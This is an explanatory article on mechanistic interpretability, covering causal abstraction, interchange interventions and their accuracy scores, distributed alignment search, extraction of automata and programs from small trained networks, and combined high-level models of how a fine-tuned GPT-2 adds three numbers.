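# Simplified models of neural network computation and the inputs on which they hold

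## What a simplified model of a network is, and what it means for it to hold

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Anyone who has the network's files can read and change every weight and every intermediate number. But a list of several million multiplications explains little about a network's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for something smaller, such as a short program, a diagram with a handful of variables or a subset of the network's parts, and propose that the network computes the same thing. Any such description is a simplified model. If it consists of named variables with a rule for computing each one from others, it is a high-level model.

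A simplified model of a network can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. It can also produce the same outputs as the network through different steps. Before anyone can test the model, they have to say what they mean by "the network computes this" and which inputs the claim covers.

### Networks and transformers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights learned in training, then applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations, and each unit that holds one is called a neuron.

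*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A network takes four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, and decides whether the pairs (x1, x2) and (x3, x4) both contain equal values or both contain unequal values. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1), max(0, x3 − x4) and max(0, x4 − x3). When x1 equals x2, the first two neurons are both 0. When x1 and x2 differ, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. The remaining layers combine the four neurons' values into the network's output.

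A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token position. It passes these vectors through a chain of layers, or blocks. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. Each block has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then combines information from them in those proportions. The second is a small feed-forward network, often called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vectors rather than replacing them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After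 the last block, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

The prompt "2+3+4=" has six tokens, so the residual stream after any one block of GPT-2 small holds 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. To explain how the network adds, we have to find the explanation's variables among these numbers.

### High-level model, alignment, domain

A complete explanation consists of a high-level model, an alignment, and a domain. For the four-input network, the high-level model has two intermediate variables, B1 and B2. B1 is true if the first pair of inputs matches, and B2 is true if the second pair matches. The model's output is true if B1 equals B2. The alignment maps these variables to the network. B1 corresponds to the first two neurons of the first layer and counts as true when they hold equal values. B2 corresponds to the other two neurons of that layer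 in the same way. The alignment leaves out the second-layer neurons. The domain is the set of inputs and manipulations on which the network and the high-level model agree within a stated error.

Without an alignment, the claim is only that the outputs match, and many quite different programs can produce the same outputs. A missing domain is easier to overlook, because readers tend to assume that the explanation holds everywhere. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a fixed task. A high-level model is a faithful interpretation of a circuit if its output stays within a given error of the circuit's output across that task's inputs. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections held to be responsible for a behaviour. By this definition every circuit is also a faithful interpretation of itself, with zero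 error, so faithfulness is useful only when the description is also simpler than the circuit.

A simplified model may need to match the network more closely on some inputs than on others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, remark that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some inputs, while faithfulness matters less on others. Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, study the domain itself, dividing the input space into a region where an interpretation works well and one where it does not.

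### Intervening and translating

The formal version of this comes from the theory of causality. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A neural network fits this definition, with neurons as variables and the layer formulas as mechanisms. A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. In the example above, fixing B2 at true means the third and fourth inputs no longer have any effect, and running the model forward shows the result.

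Now take a network L and a high-level model H, with three translations between them. The map δ turns network inputs into high-level inputs. The map τ turns a complete set of network values into a complete set of high-level values, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on H. Write run(M, b, i) for the values of all variables when model M processes input b under intervention i. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

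τ(run(L, b, i)) = run(H, δ(b), ω(i))

for every input b and every intervention i that ω covers. In words: one can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or one can translate the input and the intervention first and run the small model. Both routes have to end at the same values. The phrase "that ω covers" carries a good deal of weight here. The equation demands nothing about manipulations that ω leaves untranslated, so two people can both prove an exact transformation and have proved claims of very different reach.

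In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation for causal models in general, but it permits very loose translations. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which every high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables and no two groups overlap. In 2021 Geiger, Lu and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this into an experimental method for neural networks, in which researchers write down a high-level model, search for an alignment, and test the alignment by intervening. They tried it on BERT, a language model from Google, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that it realised parts of a logic-based high-level model. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring several variants of the theory under one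 formalism and report no consensus on which variant suits which situation.

### One swap, worked by hand

A network allows far more interventions than anyone could try, and most of them set neurons to values with no obvious meaning. Interchange interventions avoid the second problem. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another input, the source. Because the inserted values come from a real input, the high-level model determines what they should mean.

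Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes P = X + Y and then outputs P + Z. On the base input (2, 3, 4), P is 5 and the output is 9. On the source input (5, 1, 6), P is 6. If the hypothesis is right, putting the source's P into the base run must change the output from 9 to 6 + 4 = 10.

The experimenter then makes the same swap in the network. She runs it on the source and records the activations at the site that the alignment assigns to P. She runs it again on the base, overwrites that site with the recorded values, and lets the later layers finish. If the site carries X + Y, and the later layers use it that way, the network outputs 10. Other contents would lead to other outputs:

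| What the site carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| X + Y | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| X alone | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Y alone | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| Z alone | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
| Y + Z | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| X + Y + Z | 12 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 9 |

Outputs of 12 and 9 each have two possible causes here. With (5, 1, 8) as the source, each of the seven cases would produce a different output. A single swap is therefore weak evidence, and a proper test uses many pairs of inputs.

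Swapping takes more work than looking for X + Y in the activations with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity off a network's internal state. But a probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues (2021) describe a toy network with three hidden numbers, i + j, i + j + k, and k, whose final weights on the first and last are zero. A probe recovers i + j perfectly, yet swapping that number would leave the output unchanged, which shows that the network doesn't use it.

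Most researchers call an interchange intervention "activation patching", and a version that targets the connection between two components is called "path patching". Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zeros, its average value, noise, or its value on some other input. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the network still shows the behaviour. An ablation can show that a component matters but not what it computes, whereas an interchange intervention tests a specific claim about the computation.

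### What a score of 70% can mean

Real networks seldom satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. IIA never compares intermediate values directly, so a high-level model could include a variable that has no effect on the output without lowering its IIA.

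Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether the analysis is mostly right when 70% of interventions succeed for an alignment, or whether the high-level model could still be completely misleading about the network.

The same overall success rate can come from a high-level model that holds on most inputs or from one that holds on no sizeable group of them. Suppose X, Y and Z each run from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If every swap among 837 of the inputs succeeds and every swap involving one of the other 163 fails, then 837 × 837 pairs succeed, which is 70%. The model is then a good explanation on those 837 inputs, and the sensible next step is to find out what sets the rest apart. If instead every input fails with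 a random 30% of its partners, the score is again 70%, but the model holds on no sizeable group of inputs, and the successes may be due to some other quantity at the site that often leads to the same output.

The rate of agreement expected by chance also differs from task to task. When the answer is yes or no, a worthless alignment agrees about half the time, so 70% agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect. Chance agreement is much rarer when the answer is a sum from 3 to 30.

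At the other extreme, a perfect score can be uninformative. A high-level model that specifies only that the inputs determine the sum, with no intermediate steps, passes every test. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report strength alongside IIA. Strength is the share of inputs for which the hypothesis makes a non-trivial claim about the intermediate steps. Raising either measure tends to lower the other.

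### Variables that no single neuron holds

The alignments so far give each variable its own neurons. Nothing in training makes a network store quantities so tidily. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network that computes logical AND. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, and its two hidden neurons hold the point (x1, x2) turned through 20 degrees:

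h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The output is true if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

Suppose the high-level model stores the first input in V1 and the second in V2, and V1 is paired with h1. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the high-level model, giving V1 its value from the source makes it true. V2 is already true, and the output becomes true. In the network, h1 takes its source value of 0.60 and h2 keeps its base value of 0.94. They sum to 1.54 and the output stays false, so by this test the network does not implement the high-level model.

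The failure comes from the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the hidden point back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are x1 and x2. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate the point forward again, the hidden neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, and the output is true, as it should be. The network represents V1 along a direction that doesn't line up with either neuron.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for the variable. DAS then rotates the layer's activations, swaps the chosen dimensions between source and base, rotates back, and compares the network's output with the high-level model's. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network and the high-level model stay frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural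 networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later variant, Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions as well as the rotation. This made the method practical for Alpaca, a language model tuned to follow instructions.

DAS can score much higher than neuron-by-neuron alignment. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a version of the two-pairs task and tested the high-level model with both equality variables. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and 0.73 for the neuron-aligned version closest to the learned rotation. These scores are on the same swaps that DAS used to fit the rotation, so they show that a good alignment exists for those swaps but not how well it works on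 others.

Two further experiments in that paper call for some caution. The first ran DAS on random, untrained networks that performed at chance. The search found nothing when the hidden layer was small, but IIA began to rise once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The paper presents this as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure, which seems fair for layers of ordinary size. But it also means that a high IIA in a very wide layer needs to be reported alongside the score for a random network.

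The other experiment used a BERT model that judges whether replacing one word with another, such as "taxi" with "car", preserves the truth of a sentence. DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. A second rotation then split the same subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them, so the description of what was stored was wrong despite an IIA of 100%. Several high-level models can also fit the same network, so a perfect alignment may not be the only one.

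### The thesis and its rivals

Geiger and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* that patching, ablation, probing, circuit analysis and most other methods in the field are special cases of causal abstraction. This is persuasive as a point about definitions, but it does not rank the methods, because some of the special cases use models that describe very little of the network's computation. An ablation study, for instance, becomes a high-level model with three variables: the input, the output, and whether the component has been removed.

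A bolder thesis is that the strongest interpretability methods use compression or search to find a simplified model of the steps between input and output, and establish the inputs on which that model matches the network. The argument for it is that a person can reason with a small model and trust the result on those inputs.

There are three alternatives to building a simplified model. Some researchers decompose the network's weights into simple pieces, hoping to describe the mechanism itself rather than a stand-in for it. Others calculate estimates of how a network will behave across many inputs, without producing a model that a person could read. Much practical work uses tools that need no model of the computation, such as a probe that flags a certain pattern of activations.

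## Recovering automata and programs from small trained networks

The most literal simplified model of a network is a program that can replace it. Methods search for such a program by proposing a candidate, testing it against the network, and using the failures to propose a better one. The work from before 2025 is now of historical interest, but later methods still follow its pattern. That early work began with networks simpler than transformers.

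### Learning an automaton by questioning the network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and computes a new state vector from each symbol and the previous vector. In the simplest case, a classifier then accepts or rejects the sequence based on the last vector. A deterministic finite automaton also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but it has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. It accepts the sequence if it ends in one of the states designated as accepting.

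*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) obtains such an automaton with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs a teacher that can answer two types of query. The teacher answers a membership query by accepting or rejecting one word. It answers an equivalence query by confirming that a proposed automaton is correct or by supplying a counterexample, a word that the automaton classifies wrongly. L\* makes membership queries until it has a consistent table, proposes the smallest automaton that fits the table, and revises it after each counterexample.

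The trained network is the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the word. Equivalence queries are hard, because nobody can run the network on every word, and random words seldom expose a disagreement when the network accepts very few words. So Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton from the state vectors. They divide the space of vectors into regions, treat each region as one state, and use a sample vector from each region to work out where each symbol leads. Then they explore both automata in parallel.

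If the exploration reaches a word that the network and L\*'s automaton classify differently, that word is a counterexample. The rough automaton and L\*'s automaton also conflict when two words end in the same region but in different states of L\*'s automaton. Because L\*'s automaton is as small as possible, there is some ending that makes it accept one word and reject the other. The rough automaton classifies both extended words the same way, so one of the automata must be wrong. Running the network on the extended words shows which.

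Balanced brackets make a short example. Suppose L\* has proposed an automaton that handles brackets only to depth one. It has a state for "nothing open", which accepts, a state for "one bracket open", and a dead state from which no word recovers. The word "((" leads to the dead state. Two conflicts might then go as follows:

| Words in the same region | Ending | L\*'s automaton | Network | Outcome |
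|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(" and "((" | ")" | accepts "()", rejects "(()" | agrees on both | The region was too coarse; split it |
| "(" and "(()" | ")" | accepts "()", rejects "(())" | accepts both | "(())" goes to L\* as a counterexample |

After the second conflict, L\* adds a state for two open brackets, and its next automaton handles depth two. Weiss and colleagues saw a similar progression with networks they trained on strings of letters and brackets nested up to 11 deep, where each counterexample raised the automaton's depth by one. No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, because each depth needs another state, so any automaton for this task is correct only up to some maximum depth. Within 400 seconds the method reached depth 8, and the final automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the teacher looked for counterexamples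 among random words instead, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3.

### Errors behind a perfect score

One of the bracket networks had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly, but late in the extraction the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling found no such string.

Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @. The method produced no useful automaton for this network. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and did barely better than chance on the training strings.

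A third network shows most clearly why the domain matters. It learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them, again with perfect training and test accuracy. After 9.5 seconds, L\* produced exactly the right automaton for that language, which therefore agreed with the network on all 22,000 strings. But the automaton described the task rather than the network. Another 85 seconds of searching showed that the network also accepts "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. When time ran out, the automaton had grown to 118 states and still matched the network on every training string. An ordinary test set could not have distinguished it from the first automaton.

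Extraction works well when the network has learned something simple. It recovered the exact target language from 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages whose automata had five or ten states. But the method can stop too early, because the two automata can agree without either matching the network. In one run, it stopped at a two-state automaton that fitted poorly. The regions roughly align state vectors with automaton states, though Weiss and colleagues never test this alignment by overwriting a state vector.

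Later work extends the idea to other kinds of inputs and automata. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm that needs only recorded runs and works with very large or infinite alphabets, such as vectors of decimal numbers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using automata with numerical weights, which can represent probabilities, as an intermediate layer for verifying large language models.

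### From hidden states to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extract the program from the state vectors themselves. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state, much as distributed alignment search does, but without a guiding hypothesis. It also rounds weights within 0.01 of a whole number.

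This tidying can determine whether the extracted program is readable. For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, the program extracted without it is full of constants such as 198 and 483, while the tidied version stores the last five inputs in five variables and adds them up.

Next, MIPS makes the hidden states discrete. On many tasks they form tight clusters, and if the clusters lie on a regular grid, MIPS replaces them with integers. For example, the one-dimensional states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, so the network is in effect storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS can instead read them as bit strings. It tries every assignment of clusters to bit strings and keeps the one that yields the shortest program. The network's update rule is now a lookup table. MIPS searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the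 table and uses it as the body of a Python loop.

A network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit has four clusters of hidden states, which encode two bits, the output digit and the carry. If s and t are the incoming digits, the formulas are

new output = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

This is the ordinary method of adding with a carry. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool, Dafny, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program. The evidence that the network does the same comes from a finite set of test strings, and the email network shows how far such evidence can be trusted.

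MIPS solved 32 of 62 benchmark tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. They name two main causes. In some networks, noise and non-linearity blur the grid, which makes a few entries in the lookup table wrong, and no simple formula fits the table any more. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent digit, store continuous quantities instead of discrete values, and MIPS cannot represent these. MIPS sometimes failed on close variants of tasks it solved. It recovered the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed on balanced brackets.

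GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 of the same tasks from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. These results are long out of date as a comparison of programming ability. They were never the right comparison for interpretability, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only the examples and not the networks.

### Four axioms and a logic puzzle

Michaud and colleagues count a task as solved when the program's outputs are correct. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) requires more than correct outputs. It draws on abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that tracks simplified values, such as "positive" or "negative", instead of exact ones.

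The analyst cuts the network into successive pieces and the proposed program into the same number of steps. At each cut, an abstraction function translates activations into the program's symbols, and a concretisation function translates symbols back into activations. Each of the following must then hold on all but a small share ε of inputs from a stated distribution:

1. Prefix equivalence: running the program from the start to any step gives the same symbols as running the network to the same point and translating its activations.
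2. Component equivalence: if a single program step starts from the network's own translated activations, it gives the same symbols as the network's next piece.
3. Prefix replaceability: if the program performs all the steps up to some point and the network finishes the job, the final output stays the same.
4. Component replaceability: if the program performs just one step in the middle of the network's run, the final output stays the same.

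The axioms about single steps don't guarantee the ones about prefixes, because small errors at each step can build up.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-block transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x0 or not x1", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas, which had ten clauses and at most five variables.

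The network's first block works as a parser. The second term of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the first term, so its position represents the whole clause. In the second block, only 34 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer matter. Five variables allow 32 assignments, and each of these neurons responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. If any one of them fires strongly, the network answers "satisfiable", so the last step is a logical OR. The network has learned to try every assignment, although faster methods for 2-SAT exist.

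There are two versions of what the neurons compute. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and fires if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses a small decision tree for each neuron, which allows for the odd fact that satisfying some assignments makes a neuron less active. The error rates are upper 95% confidence bounds:

| Step of the program | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
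|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate assignments (decision trees) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Evaluate assignments (lists) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Combine with OR (after decision trees) | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Combine with OR (after lists) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The two evaluation rows show that the lists are worse at predicting which neurons fire but better at preserving the network's answer. A test based only on outputs, such as interchange intervention accuracy, would therefore favour the lists even though they describe the inside of the network less well. The 18.2% counts the whole formula as a failure if even one of 34 neurons is wrong. If errors were independent and equally common across neurons, each neuron would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time.

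The low replacement errors depend partly on a favourable choice in how the program's result is translated back into the network. A neuron counts as firing above 0.5, but the concretisation function, which does this translation, sets every firing neuron to 2. Without that increase, the network's answer changes on about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists. The axioms leave such choices to the analyst.

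The same freedom appears in the paper's other case, a well-known network that adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. The accepted interpretation passes with no errors if two intermediate states count as equal whenever they have the same effect later. Rounding the second step's values to one decimal place instead makes Axioms 1 and 2 fail with an ε of 1.

### Decompiling transformers

Palumbo and colleagues sketch two further axioms but don't test them. One requires the program to compile into a network with the same architecture as the original, and the other requires the weights to match too. Compilers of this kind exist for RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP program selects positions in the input, aggregates values from them, and applies functions at each position. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs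 into transformer weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reverse the process. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. However, compiled weights are far more orderly than the weights ordinary training produces.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from transformers trained in the normal way. They first rewrite the transformer as a program in their own dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The program is exactly equivalent to the transformer if the normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. However, it is too long to be useful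 to a reader, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. They then search for a simpler program by removing every part whose absence makes little difference and replacing learned tables with simple operations such as "select the previous position". For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

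Their program for brackets nested at most four deep takes only four lines. It averages over everything read so far, which gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Since the start marker occurs exactly once, its proportion gives the scale. A further "(" is allowed if

share of "(" − share of ")" < 4 × share of the start marker

After "(((" the left side is 3/4 and the right side is 1, so the program allows another opening bracket. After "((((" both sides are 4/5, so it does not. It allows a closing bracket when there are more opening than closing brackets, and it allows the string to end when the numbers of each are equal. This program uses a single number for the depth limit, whereas an automaton needs a state for each depth. The networks for depths 2 and 12 gave more complicated variants, and the one for depth 3 could not be decompiled.

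Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks still worked on the longer inputs for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and all eight yielded programs. Networks also generalised on 14 formal languages, 9 of which yielded programs. No network that failed on longer inputs yielded a program. This suggests that the networks that generalise are the ones that contain a short program. But decompilation failed for five languages on which networks generalised, so a failed decompilation can't by itself show that no such program exists. The standard for success is also fairly loose, since the program may differ from the network on up to 10% of inputs.

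Researchers can also design a network so that its program is easy to extract. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that keeps each quantity as a separate number. Each attention head learns to copy a value from a single position, and each small feed-forward unit reads only a couple of numbers, so a formula search can handle the units one by one. The extracted programs match MIPS on most of the tasks both can handle, and also cover continuous tasks such as a damped oscillator. They reach 98% on balanced brackets.

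In the most telling experiment, the task is to find the larger of two successive numbers. The standard network does this with arithmetic. After Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward units, training produced a network with the same behaviour but a different program, which uses attention to pick out the larger number.

### Programs for parts of a language model

Complete programs of this kind exist only for small networks, with at most four layers in Huang and colleagues' experiments. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) covers models with up to three billion parameters by explaining one kind of component, the attention head. Hayes and colleagues show a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of where a head attends and ask it for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. The 1,664 final programs, one for each head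 in four models, cost about $150.

A program's overlap score is the sum of the smaller of the true and predicted attention weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two words and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. With the best program for each head, the average over heads in GPT-2 small is 69% in the main text and 61% in the appendix. The language model had nearly always written that best program for a different head. Much of the success therefore came from searching a large pool of programs, and less from the quality of the program written for each head.

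Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running models with the programs. Replacing 30 to 40% of the heads reduced accuracy on question-answering tests only slightly. But deleting the same heads did about as little harm until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Many of the best-predicted heads attend mostly to the first token and contribute almost nothing. The heads replaced after those provide better evidence, because replacing them with programs does work better than deleting them. Even then, a program accounts only for which tokens a head attends to, and the original weights still determine what information the head moves and what later layers do with it.

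McCoy (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaces the process that builds a network's internal representation of its input with a single equation that encodes a symbolic structure. Behaviour stays largely the same, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in large language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Editing the symbolic structure also changes a language model's behaviour in targeted ways, which is evidence that the model uses it.

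Language models can also do more of the search, designing experiments and revising hypotheses about a circuit as results come in. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines one such system, which seemed competitive with human researchers when judged by whether it reproduced their published explanations. This test can mislead because the published explanation may be incomplete and the language model may have seen it in training. The paper proposes scoring descriptions of components by whether those components are interchangeable in the network, which doesn't require a human explanation for comparison.

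## How GPT-2 adds three numbers: several partial models for one network

The programs that researchers have extracted from small networks apply one procedure to every input. But partway through a calculation, a network may have got further on some inputs than on others, and then any single high-level model will be wrong about some inputs. Pîslar and colleagues look for this pattern in a network that adds three numbers, and use different high-level models for different groups of inputs.

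The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", where each number runs from 1 to 10, and replaced its usual next-token output with a classifier that picks the sum. The resulting network solves the task perfectly. Because this toy task has only 1,000 possible prompts, they could try every swap between two of them.

### Seven guesses about each layer

Each candidate high-level model has one intermediate variable, P, and computes the output from P and whichever numbers P leaves out.

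| State of the sum | What P holds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing summed | X, or Y, or Z | P plus the other two numbers |
| One pair summed | X + Y, or Y + Z, or X + Z | P plus the remaining number |
| Everything summed | X + Y + Z | P |

Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for P in the residual stream across all six token positions, for every layer and every candidate. They tried subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions and got similar results.

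Up to layer 4, the models for X, Y and Z each have high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so the network still represents the three numbers separately. At layer 11, only the X + Y + Z model works. In the layers between, the other six models are all only partly accurate, and the models for X + Y and for Z are the most accurate of them. These two are consistent with each other, since Z remains separate once the network has merged X and Y. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the X + Y model is more accurate than those for the other pairs because GPT-2's attention can't use later tokens. When GPT-2 processes Y, it has access to X but not to Z.

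The X + Y + Z model is perfectly accurate at every layer, even the first, where the network has not added anything yet. This is because swapping all three numbers has the same effect as swapping their sum: the output becomes the source's total. The model's success therefore shows only that 256 of the 4,608 dimensions can carry everything the output depends on. The pair models have a similar weakness, since a site that holds X and Y separately, before the network adds them, would pass every test for X + Y. The evidence that the network has added them is that X and Y can no longer be swapped separately.

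Because the alignments span all six positions, they don't show where in the prompt GPT-2 does the addition. *All for One* (2025) studies Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta that adds three numbers without special training, and finds that the calculation happens at the last token, using information passed to it from the other tokens.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the middling scores that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. Average scores can't establish this without a search for groups of inputs on which one candidate consistently works.

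### Combined models and the price of a safe answer

A combined model divides the input space into regions and assigns each region its own high-level model. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up division by the size of X:

- If X is at most 3, the network adds X + Y first, then Z.
- If X is 4, 5 or 6, it adds Y + Z first, then X.
- If X is above 6, it produces the whole sum in one step.

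For the prompt "2+5+4=", the variable for X + Y is 7 and the output is 7 + 4. The variables for the other two regions are switched off. For "5+2+4=", the variable for Y + Z is 6 and the output is 5 + 6.

The one-step model is the trivial model, which is always faithful on this task only because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. For a combined model, the formula for strength is therefore

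strength = 1 − (number of inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (number of all inputs)

If 250 of the 1,000 prompts go to the trivial model, the strength is 0.75. If all of them do, faithfulness is perfect but the strength is 0. Assigning every prompt to the X + Y model gives a strength of 1, but many of the swaps at layer 7 would then fail. A researcher can instead set a minimum faithfulness and look for the strongest combined model that reaches it.

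Geiger and colleagues tried a stricter version in 2021, searching 1,000 examples for the largest set on which one high-level model passes every swap. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap is enough to exclude an input.

### Assigning inputs to models

The search starts by scoring every pair of inputs under every non-trivial candidate. A pair scores 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. The faithfulness of a region is the average score of the pairs inside it. Given a threshold λ, the algorithm then repeats three steps:

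1. For each candidate, take the unassigned inputs in order, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, and add each one to a region if the region's average stays at or above λ.
2. Keep the largest region found for any candidate, and assign its inputs to that candidate.
3. Go back to the first step with the inputs that are left. When no candidate can take any more, give the rest to the trivial model.

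Here is an invented example with five inputs, A to E, and two candidates:

| Pair | Score under the X + Y model | Score under the Z model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.5 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.5 |
| D and E | 0 | 1 |
| The other four pairs | 0 | 0 |

Let λ be 0.8. Under the X + Y model, the search starts with A and adds B, for an average of 1. Adding C brings the average to 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, which is still above λ. Adding D would lower it to 3 / 6, and adding E instead would lower it to 2.5 / 6, so the search leaves both out. Only D and E can be grouped under the Z model. The search therefore assigns A, B and C to the X + Y model and, in the next round, D and E to the Z model. The combined model has a strength of 1, compared with 0.6 for the X + Y model alone and 0.4 for the Z model alone.

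When λ is 1, C no longer qualifies for the X + Y region. It is assigned to the trivial model instead, and the strength drops to 0.8.

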